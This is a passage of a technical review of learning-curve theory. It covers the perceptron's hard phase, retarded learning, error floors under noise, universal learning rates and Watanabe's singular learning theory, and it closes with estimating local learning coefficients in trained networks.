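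More complicated networks with binary weights can have the same gap. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) calculates that a network with two hidden units and ±1 weights jumps to perfect generalisation at α ≈ 1.54, and that message passing again needs more data than the optimal learner.

By contrast, a perceptron with normally distributed weights has no hard phase. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) found that even logistic regression comes extremely close to the Bayes learner's error if its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) is well tuned. Barbier and colleagues found, however, that on the Ising perceptron tuned logistic regression did not reach perfect generalisation anywhere near the message-passing threshold.

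### Does the hard phase have to be hard?

Nobody has proved that efficient algorithms must fail in the hard phase. Barbier and colleagues call this a "formidable open question" but tend to think that no efficient algorithm succeeds there. *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* (2018) reports a similar belief that no efficient algorithm can beat message passing on a wide class of problems.

One reason for this belief is that different methods stop working at the same point. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) lists belief propagation, spectral methods and a version of simulated annealing that runs several linked copies, though the evidence for the last is numerical.

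The clearest counterexample is planted XOR-SAT, in which each example reveals whether the sum of a group of hidden bits is odd or even. Message passing gets stuck unless there are vastly more examples than unknowns. But each example is a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves the problem quickly. Benedetti and colleagues treat this as an exception due to the linear structure. No one has found such structure in the perceptron, but that doesn't prove there is none.

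Recent hardness results rule out large families of algorithms for problems related to this one. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an Ising perceptron that has to fit random labels in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*. Researchers expect almost every solution to be isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the weights. Yet fast algorithms can find solutions when there are few enough labels. The usual explanation is that they find rare solutions in dense clusters.

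Gong and colleagues proved half of this explanation. They considered stable algorithms, whose output changes little if the data change slightly. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 84%. If it almost always finds a solution, that solution is almost never isolated.

In the hard phase, the teacher is an isolated solution too, but isolation alone doesn't explain why the problem is hard or rule out a stable algorithm that finds the teacher. The teacher is still isolated above α ≈ 1.493, where message passing finds it easily. This is possible because the teacher's labels, unlike random ones, contain information about where the teacher is.

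Another approach is to study algorithms that compute a polynomial of the data. A common heuristic is that polynomials of degree D are about as powerful as algorithms that take n^D steps on a problem of size n. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) uses this approach to show hardness up to the thresholds of the best known algorithms for several estimation problems.

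*Degree-$o(n)$ optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (2026) goes further for one problem, recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix. Under a stability condition, no polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than n can beat message passing. If the heuristic is right, beating it would take almost exponential time. The paper notes that the heuristic fails for some models, but describes this problem as one of the safest cases. A corresponding result for the Ising perceptron with a teacher would be much more relevant here.

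### When nothing is learned at first

Some learners make no progress at all until they reach a critical sample size, an effect that physicists call retarded learning.

An ordinary perceptron starts to learn immediately. The inputs that the teacher labels yes tend to point slightly towards the teacher's weight vector, so their average indicates its direction. With few examples, a random student's overlap with the teacher is about 0.64α. If the label instead depends only on the size of the weighted sum and not on its sign, an input and its negative always get the same label. The average of the yes inputs is then zero and gives no information about the teacher's weights.

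Herschkowitz and Opper (2001), in *Retarded Learning*, proved that the delay occurs in a problem without labels. Their data are points in N dimensions, and the learner has to discover one special direction in the distribution. In their main example, the points follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction except the special one, where the variance is 1 + A. The average of the points is zero in every direction, so it again doesn't help the learner.

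They compared the best possible learner with a trivial one that assumes there is no special direction. As long as

α ≤ 1/A²

the best learner's advantage is zero to leading order in N. With A = −0.5, so that the variance in the special direction is half as large as elsewhere, the learner needs at least four points per dimension before it can discover anything.

The threshold again depends on the balance between entropy and evidence. The directions whose overlap with the special one is q have a prior volume proportional to about e^(−Nq²/2) when q is small. In Herschkowitz and Opper's bound, the data can increase their weight by a factor of about e^(NαA²q²/2). Both exponents are proportional to q², so the entropy term is larger at every small overlap until αA² reaches 1. For an ordinary perceptron, the evidence includes a term proportional to q, which is larger than the q² terms when q is small,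 so learning starts with the first few examples.

The limit also holds if the special direction must be a vector of +1s and −1s, so discreteness doesn't help at this stage. Herschkowitz and Opper proved that the best learner beats the trivial one above some larger α, but this second threshold has no simple formula.

In simulations with N = 100 and A = −0.5, a practical method that picks the single most probable direction predicted worse than the trivial learner until α was about 7.5. The method always treats its chosen direction as special, which makes its predictions worse when the choice is little better than a guess. The Bayes learner avoids this by averaging over all the directions that are still plausible.

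A long delay and a sudden drop can occur in the same problem. Barbier and colleagues studied a perceptron with ±1 weights that outputs yes when the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. When the cutoff makes half the labels yes, even the best learner does no better than chance until α = 1, the lowest value that the counting argument allows, where its error drops to zero. Message passing does no better than chance until α = 1.36 and finds the rule only at about 1.566. A standard neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with a considerably larger training set.

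For a fast algorithm, the delay can be much longer. Benedetti and colleagues analysed a perceptron with ±1 weights that reverses its usual answer when the size of the weighted sum is below a cutoff γ. At γ ≈ 1.18, the two kinds of example cancel, and the average of the yes inputs no longer points towards the teacher. According to the replica-symmetric calculation, message passing then does no better than random guessing at any fixed α. It needs about 7 examples per weight to find the teacher when γ is 0.1 away from this value, and about 68 when γ is 0.01 away. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that related perceptrons, whose output switches many times, could be useful in cryptography, where it helps to have a rule that is easy to apply but hard to recover from examples.

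## How fast does the error fall when the rule is noisy or out of reach?

Most of the sudden drops described so far occur in classes that contain a perfect rule. With real data, the class often contains no perfect rule, because some labels are wrong or the class is too simple. The learning curve then approaches a floor, ε_min, which is the error of the best rule in the class. Haussler and colleagues extended their crossing theorem to this case and found that a floor of one or two per cent can remove a sudden drop.

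Their learner now picks a rule with the fewest training mistakes, since there may be no rule that makes none.

### When a worse rule beats the best one

In a realisable problem, one mistake eliminates a rule. Here even the best rule, h*, makes mistakes, so a worse rule h remains a candidate as long as it does at least as well as h* on the sample. The probability of this depends on how often h and h* disagree.

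Suppose h* is wrong on 10% of examples and h on 12%. If h makes all the mistakes of h* and some of its own, they disagree on 2% of examples, and h is wrong on all of those. The first such example eliminates h, and after 228 examples in total the chance that h remains is 1%. If they are never wrong on the same example, they disagree on 22% of examples, and h is right on nearly half of those. It then takes about 5,050 examples to guarantee the same 1%.

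In general, let v be the probability that h and h* disagree, and let Δε = ε − ε_min be the amount by which h is worse. Then

probability that h survives m examples ≤ [1 − v + √(v² − Δε²)]^m

The proof has three steps:

1. Score each example +1 if only h is wrong, −1 if only h* is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The first two outcomes have probabilities p₊ = (v + Δε)/2 and p₋ = (v − Δε)/2. For h to survive, the total score must be zero or less.
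2. For any positive λ, the quantity e^(−λ × total) is at least 1 whenever the total is zero or less. The probability of survival is therefore at most the average of this quantity, which is (p₊e^(−λ) + p₀ + p₋e^λ)^m, where p₀ is the probability of a zero score.
3. The best choice of λ gives [1 − (√p₊ − √p₋)²]^m, which is the same as the formula above.

The energy per example, u, is minus the logarithm of the expression in square brackets. It is always at least Δε²/(2v), so frequent disagreement makes a bad rule harder to eliminate. We don't need to know v exactly, because any upper limit on it gives a valid energy. One limit always holds: two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so v ≤ ε + ε_min. This gives the universal energy bound

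u(ε) = −ln[1 − (√ε − √ε_min)²]

When ε_min is zero, this is −ln(1−ε), the energy for a realisable problem. The rest of the crossing theorem is unchanged, so in the thermodynamic limit the learner's error is at most the largest ε at which the entropy s(ε) meets αu(ε).

### From 1/α to 1/√α

Combining the universal energy with a simple count of the rules gives a new version of the cardinality bound. With probability at least 1−δ,

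ε ≤ ε_min + 2√(ε_min L/m) + L/m, where L = ln(|F|/δ)

For a large class we can ignore δ. If we measure the sample in units of ln|F|, so that α = m/ln|F|, the excess over the floor is at most 2√(ε_min/α) + 1/α. The two terms are equal at α = 1/(4ε_min). Before that point the bound falls roughly as 1/α, and after it roughly as 1/√α. With a floor of 1%, the crossover is at α = 25:

| α | 1/α term | 1/√α term | Bound on the excess error |
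|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 12.6% | 53% |
| 25 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2,500 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.44% |

So the two worst-case rates, d/m for realisable problems and √(d/m) for the rest, can both appear in a single curve. Vapnik had also noted this. While the learner's error is far above the best rule's, the problem behaves as if it were realisable. Extrapolating from that early stage would be too optimistic, because ten times as much data cuts the excess error by nearly a factor of ten at first but later by only about three.

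### How little noise removes the sudden drop

Haussler and colleagues applied the theorem to two versions of the Ising perceptron. When a student can match the teacher exactly, the perceptron's error bound drops suddenly to zero at α = 1.448.

In the first version, all the teacher's weights are +1, but every student must have at least a certain fraction of its weights set to −1, so no student's error can fall below a floor, ε_min. The entropy curve is the same as before, except that it is cut off to the left of ε_min. With the universal energy and a floor of 0.5%, the bound still drops suddenly from about 21% to about 1.2% at α = 2.063. As the floor rises, the drop occurs at larger α. The last drop is at α = 2.659, where ε_min = 1.224%, and for any higher floor the bound decreases continuously.

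A floor of 0.01224 corresponds to only about one wrong weight in 2,700. This small restriction matters because the noiseless drop required nearly correct rules to have very little entropy compared with their energy. Near the floor, the energy is now proportional to Δε² instead of Δε, so it is much smaller. The entropy at the floor is also above zero, because exponentially many students have exactly the minimum number of wrong weights.

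In the second version, the class includes the teacher's weights, but the teacher labels each input after adding Gaussian noise that the student doesn't see. The bound has a sudden drop only if ε_min is below 0.01969, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation about 6% of the input's. The last drop is at α = 2.6136. Even when there is a drop, it ends at an error somewhat above ε_min.

Learning with a class that is too simple can be equivalent to learning a noisy rule. Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* studies a student that sees only some of the teacher's inputs, where the contribution of the missing inputs acts as Gaussian noise. Under this equivalence, the sudden drop in Haussler and colleagues' bound disappears if the student misses about 0.4% of the teacher's inputs.

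The true curve seems to keep its sudden drop at higher noise levels than the bound does. Using the replica method with one step of replica symmetry breaking, Sporre found that the drop disappears when ε_min is about 0.032, or when the student misses about 1% of the inputs. The last drop is at α = 1.83, compared with 2.6136 for the bound. Sporre considers the bound tight. That is fair for the correlation between the clean and noisy sums at which the drop disappears, which is 0.998 for the bound and 0.995 for the replica result, but in the replica result the drop persists up to about 1.6 times as much noise.

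Sporre attributes the disappearance to changes in the regions of weight space where the free energy has a minimum. With little noise, a region of poor students and a region of good students coexist, and the error drops when the good region becomes dominant. More noise enlarges both regions until they overlap, and the student then moves gradually from one to the other. In the high-temperature limit, the drop occurs as long as the error floor is below about 8.4%.

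### Four bounds for one noisy perceptron

Haussler and colleagues used the perceptron with input noise to compare crude and careful versions of the entropy and the energy. The crude entropy is a constant, as in the cardinality bound, while the careful one counts the students at each error. Near the error floor, the fraction of mismatched weights is proportional to Δε, so the entropy is of order Δε ln(1/Δε).

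For the energy, the crude choice is the universal bound, which allows the student and the best rule to disagree on up to ε + ε_min of the inputs. But the actual disagreement is

v(ε) = (1/π) arccos[cos(πε)/cos(πε_min)]

which is of order √Δε near the floor. A student whose weight vector is at a small angle θ to the teacher's disagrees with it on a fraction θ/π of inputs. These inputs lie close to the boundary, where noise makes the labels almost coin tosses, so the disagreement raises the error only in proportion to θ². Putting v ~ √Δε into Δε²/(2v) gives an energy of order Δε^(3/2), which is larger than the universal bound's Δε² when Δε is small.

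Setting each entropy equal to α times each energy gives four bounds on the excess error:

| | Constant entropy | Entropy counted by error |
|---|---|---|
| Universal energy | α^(−1/2) | (ln α)/α |
| Energy from actual disagreement | α^(−2/3) | ((ln α)/α)² |

If we set all the constants to one, the bounds at α = 1,000 are 3.2% and 0.69% in the top row, and 1% and 0.005% in the bottom row. All four are valid for the same learner on the same data. They differ only because the person deriving each bound knows a different amount about the class and the inputs.

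The fastest of the four, ((ln α)/α)², appears to have the right form. Sporre's calculation gives the same decay at zero temperature, and its replica-symmetric version gives (ln α)/α above zero temperature.

### A single number for the exponent

The same reasoning gives a general classification of learning curves at large α. Near the floor, the crossing condition is

s(Δε) = αΔε²/(2v(Δε))

Multiplying both sides by v shows that only the product of the entropy and the disagreement matters. Suppose this product scales as Δε^x. Then Δε^x ~ αΔε², and solving for Δε gives

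Δε ~ α^(−1/(2−x)) for x < 2

For the four bounds above, x is 0, 1/2, 1 and 3/2 if we ignore logarithms. The formula gives exponents of −1/2, −2/3, −1 and −2, which match the table. It also works for realisable problems, where v equals ε. A constant entropy gives x = 1 and the usual 1/α rate, and an entropy of √ε gives x = 3/2 and a 1/α² rate.

If x is greater than 2, as in the noiseless Ising perceptron, where x = 3, the energy exceeds the entropy at every small enough Δε, so the error must drop abruptly to the floor. This conclusion depends on the entropy being zero at the floor, which is not the case if exponentially many rules are tied for best, as in the perceptron with restricted weights.

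When x is exactly 2 and the product has no logarithmic factor, the error falls continuously and reaches the floor at a finite α. If the product is instead Δε² ln(1/Δε), the condition becomes ln(1/Δε) ~ α, so the excess error falls exponentially with α.

The classification shows that the kind of noise can matter more than the amount. If we flip each label of the Ising perceptron with probability 10%, wherever the input lies, the labels near the boundary are as reliable as any others. A small disagreement with the teacher then raises the error in direct proportion, so the product again has x = 3 and the sudden drop remains. The energy is −ln(1 − 0.4v), and the theorem's bound on the error drops from about 33% to the 10% floor at about four examples per weight. Random label flips leave a sudden drop at any rate below 50%, whereas noise in the inputs removes it from the bound even when the error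 floor is only 2%.

Sporre found a similar contrast in a committee machine, a network that takes a majority vote of many small perceptrons. When only the vote is noisy, the error drops suddenly to its minimum at every noise level, but with noisy inputs the network behaves like the single perceptron.

The exponent x describes only the end of the learning curve. For the perceptron with input noise, x = 3/2 and the error approaches its final value smoothly, but if the noise is low enough, the error first drops suddenly.

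### Four types of learning curves

*Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* had proposed a classification for realisable rules only. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, also covered noisy ones, using the annealed approximation. They let the number of examples t grow and found these four types:

- 1/t, for a deterministic machine with a noiseless teacher and a single correct setting of the parameters
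- 1/t², for the same machine when a whole region of settings is correct
- 1/√t, for a deterministic machine with a noisy teacher
- c + 1/t, for a machine whose own output is random, where c is a constant error that never goes away

A learner with one parameter illustrates the 1/t² type. The correct region keeps all its weight, while the nearby wrong settings that still fit the data have a total weight of about 1/t. Each of these has an error of about 1/t, so the average error is about 1/t². A learner that always picked the worst setting that fits the data would still have an error of about 1/t.

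The 1/√t type is less reliable, because the annealed approximation generally fails when labels are noisy. In *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992) found that when the boundary is blurred and a learner minimises training error, the gap between its error and the error floor shrinks as t^(−2/3).

A short calculation gives this rate. If the learner misplaces the boundary by a small distance b, it disagrees with the best rule on a fraction of examples proportional to b, but its error rises only by about b². Over t examples, the misplaced boundary should make about tb² more mistakes than the best rule, and chance changes this difference by about √(tb). The two quantities are equal when b is about t^(−1/3), so the excess error is about t^(−2/3). This exponent matches the second of Haussler and colleagues' bounds with x = 1/2, so that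 bound gives the actual rate for a boundary that can move continuously.

Kabashima and Shinomoto also examined a learner that fits a model of each label's probability by maximum likelihood and derives its boundary from that model. If the model is right, the excess error falls as 1/t, much faster than for a learner that minimises mistakes. If the true distribution is outside the model, the error generally approaches a higher floor, at a rate of 1/√t. Minimising mistakes doesn't depend on a correct model of the noise.

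### Rates for a fixed source of data

The theory of universal learning also describes how fast error eventually falls, but it keeps the class and the source of data fixed as m grows. This can change the rate. For example, suppose the only wrong rule has error ε, and the learner uses it whenever it fits all m examples. The learner's average error is then ε(1−ε)^m, which falls exponentially for any fixed ε. But if we choose the worst ε for each m, which is 1/(m+1), the error falls only as about 0.37/m.

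In *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, Schuurmans (1997) showed that no learner for a continuous class can beat 1/m for every target and every distribution of inputs, but finite classes always have exponential curves. Schuurmans also found the boundary between these cases for chains, which are classes whose rules can be put in order, such as cutoffs. An exponential rate is possible if the chain is dense nowhere, as with whole-number cutoffs, but some target and distribution force a rate of 1/m if it is dense somewhere, as when a cutoff can be any fraction.

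Bousquet and colleagues extended this to all classes by asking how long inputs can keep a learner uncertain. Their test is a Littlestone tree, a branching sequence of inputs where each input depends on the previous labels and every sequence of labels fits some rule in the class. The tree can be infinite with real-valued cutoffs, because there is always another apple size between the largest rejected apple and the smallest accepted one. If the cutoffs are whole numbers, only a few remain once the machine accepts a grade 7 apple, so that branch has to end and the tree can't be infinite.

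In the realisable case, a class with at least three rules has an exponential rate if it has no infinite Littlestone tree. If it has one, the rate is 1/m, unless the class also has an infinite tree of a more demanding kind, in which each step uses a larger batch of inputs than the last and allows every combination of labels. The rate can then be arbitrarily slow.

Hanneke and Shay Moran found that the same trees determine the rates for infinite classes when no rule is perfect. The exponential rate becomes very slightly slower than exponential. The 1/m rate becomes o(m^(−1/2)), so for each source the excess error eventually falls faster than 1/√m, though the margin can be arbitrarily small. Finite classes keep an exponential rate.

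A learner that just minimises training error can do much worse than the best learner. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, proved that the excess error of such a learner is guaranteed to fall exponentially only if the class is finite. For an infinite class, the rate is o(m^(−1/2)) if the VC dimension is finite and can be arbitrarily slow if it is infinite. For example, when the class consists of cutoffs at positive whole numbers and the labels are noisy, the best learner's rate is nearly exponential, while minimising training error guarantees only o(m^(−1/2)).

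As in the realisable case, the rate can also depend on the target. Hanneke and Xu considered all the sources that share a given target. They found that if each one leaves a gap between the lowest error and the next lowest, and the class meets a technical condition, the learner's excess error falls exponentially for every one of these sources. If any of them leaves no gap, the guarantee is weaker.

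### Why a fixed class can behave differently

The Ising perceptron has a finite number of rules for any fixed N, so its excess error must eventually fall exponentially, even with noisy inputs. In the thermodynamic limit, however, the bound is ((ln α)/α)², which falls more slowly. Haussler and colleagues note in a footnote that the two limits can differ. The difference comes from the rules closest to the teacher.

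With N = 1,000 weights and enough input noise for an error floor of 5%, changing one of the teacher's weights raises the error by about 0.4 percentage points and produces a rule that disagrees with the teacher on about 2% of inputs. The energy bound for such a rule is about 0.0004 per example. There are 1,000 of these rules, and it takes about 17,000 examples, or 17 per weight, to bring the expected number that match or beat the teacher below one. The exponential decline starts around that point.

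With a million weights, the closest rules are much harder to tell from the teacher, and the same calculation puts the starting point at about 1,100 examples per weight. The starting point grows in proportion to √N ln N, so if N goes to infinity while α stays fixed, the learner never reaches it and only the power law remains.

The universal rates don't show which stage a particular learner is in, because their constants may depend arbitrarily on the source of data. The perceptron's error eventually falls exponentially, but the power law is the better guide for a perceptron with a million weights and 20 examples per weight, while the exponential rate is better for one with 1,000 weights and 100 examples per weight.

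## What replaces the parameter count when parameters are continuous?

Counting the rules at each level of error doesn't work when the weights are continuous, because the union bound's sum is then infinite. Two alternatives are to count rules only up to a chosen resolution, or to measure how much prior probability lies close to the truth. The second approach gives a number, λ, that replaces the parameter count. For models with redundant parameters, λ can be much smaller than the parameter count suggests.

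### Covering the class with a finite net

Haussler and colleagues sketch the first approach, which replaces the class with a finite set of rules called a γ-cover. Every rule in the class disagrees with at least one rule in the cover on at most a fraction γ of inputs. For example, if apple grades and cutoffs are real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 50 cutoffs spaced 0.02 apart form a 1% cover.

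The learner picks the rule in the cover that makes the fewest training mistakes. The target may fall between two of these rules, so this is a problem with an unreachable target and an error floor of at most γ. A finer cover lowers the floor but contains more rules. For the real-valued cutoffs, the cardinality bound for unrealisable problems gives these limits after 1,000 examples, with 95% confidence:

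| Coarseness γ | Rules in the cover | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 1.5% |

The best cover is much finer than the error it guarantees, because the error bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rules in the cover. A class of VC dimension d has a γ-cover with on the order of (1/γ)^d rules for any distribution of inputs. Setting γ near 1/m then gives an error of about d ln(m)/m.

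To build a γ-cover, we can start with any rule and keep adding rules that disagree with all the chosen ones on at least a fraction γ of inputs. The resulting cover is at most about as large as the smallest γ/2-cover. Haussler and colleagues state that it is at most twice as large as the smallest γ-cover, but this isn't true in general. Suppose one rule rejects everything and 100 others each accept a different 1% of inputs. The first rule is a 1% cover by itself, yet a search that starts with one of the others adds all the rest. For a class of dimension d, using γ/2 instead of γ adds only about d ln 2 to the logarithm of the cover size, so the error has little effect.

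The full version of the method uses the entropy curve of each cover instead of its total size, and takes the lowest error bound over all γ. The learner would have to know the input distribution and all these curves, and Haussler and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to implement. But the Bayes learner has the lowest average error of any learner, so a bound on this one can also apply to Bayes. They also knew of no natural infinite class whose learning curve was anything but a power law, which left them unsure how much a finer theory would add. (The perceptron with a periodic output, whose error drops suddenly even with continuous weights, is arguably such a class.)

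### The prior weight near the truth

A cover measures the size of the whole class, but a Bayesian learner's progress depends on how much of the prior is close to the truth. This is easier to calculate if hypotheses predict probabilities. A learner's log-loss on an example is −ln of the probability it gave to the outcome. Its error here is the average amount by which its log-loss exceeds that of the true distribution. For a single hypothesis, this error is the relative entropy K between the truth and the hypothesis.

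Suppose the prior weight of hypotheses with K below δ is proportional to δ^λ when δ is small. The learning curve then follows in four steps:

1. After m examples, the data have multiplied a hypothesis's weight, compared with the truth's, by about e^(−mK).
2. Hypotheses with K well below 1/m keep most of their weight, and those with K far above 1/m lose nearly all of it. The weight that remains is therefore proportional to m^(−λ).
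3. The learner's accumulated excess log-loss is −ln of the remaining weight, which is λ ln m plus a constant.
4. The next example adds λ ln(m+1) − λ ln m, or about λ/m.

A coin with an unknown bias has λ = ½. If the coin is fair, a hypothesis that puts the probability of heads at ½ + x has a relative entropy of about 2x², so the prior weight on hypotheses with relative entropy below δ is proportional to √δ. With a uniform prior, the accumulated excess averages about 1.6 after 100 tosses, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.9 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tosses adds ½ ln 10, or 1.15.

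In a noiseless problem a wrong rule's relative entropy is infinite, so the energy −ln(1−ε) replaces K. For the real-valued cutoffs, the prior weight of rules with error below ε is 2ε, so λ = 1. After m apples, the next label carries 1/(m+2) nats of information on average (a nat is 1.44 bits). The main inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.72/(m+2) on the Gibbs learner's probability of a wrong label, and the actual value is 0.67/(m+2). For the continuous perceptron, λ is about N and the next label carries about 1/α nats, so the bound is 0.72/α, compared with 0.62/α from the replica method.

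### Which distance to use

Manfred Opper and David Haussler turned the volume argument into bounds in *Bounds for Predictive Errors in the Statistical Mechanics of Supervised Learning* (Physical Review Letters, 1995). Their upper and lower bounds on the accumulated log-loss agree as m grows. They concluded that the information gained from a new example falls as a dimension divided by m, where the dimension describes how small volumes of rules scale. For a smooth model with N parameters, the gain is N/(2m), so its dimension under this convention is N/2, the same as λ.

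Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, gave a more general treatment, which they shortened for the Annals of Statistics in 1997. If the truth comes from the prior, the Bayes learner's average total is the mutual information between the parameters and the data. For noiseless labels this is the entropy H_m that bounds the number of mistakes. They proved that the total lies between two averages over possible truths:

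−⟨ln ∫ ρ^m⟩ ≤ total ≤ −⟨ln ∫ e^(−mK)⟩

Each integral runs over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The upper bound uses relative entropy, and the lower bound uses ρ, the integral of √(pq), where p and q are the densities of the truth and the hypothesis. ρ is 1 if the densities are identical and 0 if no outcome is possible under both. Both proofs use little more than Jensen's inequality.

For nearby hypotheses in a smooth model, −ln ρ is about a quarter of the relative entropy, so the lower bound behaves like the upper bound with a quarter of the data. This lowers it by only a constant, λ ln 4, so both bounds grow as λ ln m.

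Squaring the distance changes the dimension, but multiplying it by a constant does not. Haussler and Opper state many of their results in terms of the Hellinger distance, whose square, 2(1−ρ), is about half the relative entropy when both are small. If the prior weight within Hellinger distance r scales as r^D, the weight within relative entropy δ scales as δ^(D/2), so λ = D/2. The same smooth model therefore has dimension N when measured by Hellinger distance and N/2 when measured by relative entropy, although the predicted loss is identical.

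Haussler and Opper also analyzed a case where the parameter count gives the wrong answer under either convention. Suppose waiting times have an unknown minimum θ, and the excess over θ is exponentially distributed. The smallest of m observations locates θ to within about 1/m, whereas the coin's bias is uncertain by about 1/√m. The squared Hellinger distance grows in proportion to the shift in θ, rather than to its square. The accumulated loss is therefore about ln m, twice that of a smooth one-parameter model. The upper bound needs an extra step because any guess above θ has infinite relative entropy. Haussler and Opper avoid this by mixing a little of a broader distribution into each hypothesis.

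For the worst possible truth, the accumulated loss again depends on a covering trade-off. Let M(r) be the smallest number of sets of Hellinger diameter r that cover all the models; its logarithm is called the metric entropy. The cover contributes ln M(r) to the loss, and its coarseness contributes about mr². Reducing r raises the first term and lowers the second, and under mild conditions the worst-case total is roughly the value at which the two are equal. With D dimensions this gives (D/2) ln m. For models with unlimited features, the total can grow as a power of m instead.

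In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby find the same logarithm in the information that past data provide about future data. For a source with finitely many unknown parameters, this information grows as ln m, with a coefficient that measures the effective dimension. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* attributes the growth to the density of models near the truth rather than the number of parameters. The two descriptions agree for well-behaved models.

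### When parameters are redundant

The formula λ = N/2 assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different distribution and that relative entropy rises quadratically in every direction away from the true parameters. Models that meet both conditions are called regular, and models that don't are called singular. Neural networks are usually singular. For instance, if a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing what the network computes.

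Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends the volume argument to these models. If K is an analytic function of the parameters, the prior weight within δ has the form

c δ^λ (ln 1/δ)^(μ−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, and μ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In singular models λ can be far below N/2. The result depends on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which provides a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers, at least locally. The volume is then easy to calculate. For K = a^(2j) b^(2k), for example, λ is the smaller of 1/(2j) and 1/(2k), and μ is 2 if they are equal.

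Watanabe proved that the Bayes learner's error is about λ/m for large m, as *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) recounts.

Consider the model y = abx + noise, where x and the noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and suppose the truth is ab = 0. The relative entropy is a²b²/2. It is zero everywhere on the two axes a = 0 and b = 0, and not only at a single point. If the prior is uniform on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the weight within δ is

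√(2δ) × [1 + ½ ln(1/(2δ))]

The first model therefore has λ = ½ and μ = 2. The regular model y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with the same prior and true values a = b = 0, has prior weight πδ/2 within δ of the truth, so λ = 1. At δ = 0.0001, the first model has 7.4% of its prior within δ of the truth, while the regular model has 0.016%.

The leading term in the Bayes error is therefore 1/(2m) for y = abx, even though that model has two parameters, and 1/m for the regular model. For y = abx, the multiplicity also subtracts ln ln m from the accumulated loss, and so about 1/(m ln m) from the error. This correction is still 29% of the leading term at m = 1,000.

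The model y = abx behaves like a one-parameter model because only the product ab matters, but λ can also depend on the true function. Suppose the output is a(b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀), which has eleven parameters. If the true function is linear and nonzero, λ = 5, as in ordinary regression with ten coefficients. If it is zero, the model fits well whenever a is near zero, whatever the ten b's are, and λ falls to ½. The Bayes learner then needs about a tenth as much data to reach a given error as it does when the true function is nonzero.

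No one has to specify in advance which case applies. A region of parameters whose lowest relative entropy is K₀ contributes weight of about e^(−mK₀) × m^(−λ) to the posterior. With little data, a slightly inaccurate region with a small λ can have the most weight. As m grows, the first factor matters more, and the posterior can shift to a more accurate region with a larger λ. Among equally accurate regions, the one with the smallest λ gets the most weight, which *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

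### The Gibbs learner's extra cost

The Gibbs learner's error also depends on how much predictions vary across the posterior. At T = 1 the error is

(λ + ν)/m

where ν is the singular fluctuation. To define ν, take the posterior variance of the log-probability of each training example and add these variances up. As *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) explains, the expected value of this sum approaches 2ν as m grows.

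In a regular model whose class contains the truth, ν = λ = N/2, so the Bayes error is N/(2m) and the Gibbs error is N/m. The Gibbs error is the sum of two equal parts. The difference between the best-fitting parameters and the truth contributes N/(2m) on average, and the difference between a random draw from the posterior and the best-fitting parameters contributes another N/(2m).

For y = abx with ab = 0, ν is ½. Only the product ab affects the predictions, and as its posterior narrows, its prior becomes almost flat across that range, as it would for an ordinary regression coefficient. The Gibbs error is therefore about 1/m. In general, ν is harder to understand than λ. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) describes the relation between ν and singularity theory as still unknown.

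### Estimating λ in a trained network

Mathematicians have found exact values of λ for some families of models, including mixtures and factor analysis. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) deals with models with two parameters. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. A network with two 100 × 100 matrices has 20,000 parameters. Half of that is 10,000, but λ is 5,000 if the true function is an invertible matrix and 3,750 if it is zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits on λ for three-layer networks with nonlinear units.

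Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. If the prior weight of hypotheses with excess loss K below δ scales as δ^λ, then the prior average of e^(−sK) is proportional to s^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to s, as physicists do with the free energy, shows that the average K is λ/s when hypotheses are sampled from the prior reweighted by e^(−sK). Multiplying that average by s gives λ.

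In practice, the sampler uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small gradient step plus random noise. A penalty on distance from the trained weights keeps the sampler near them. The estimate is s times the average rise in training loss. In theory, s should be m/ln m. Edmund Lau and colleagues developed this estimator and call the result the local learning coefficient, because it describes only the region around one solution.

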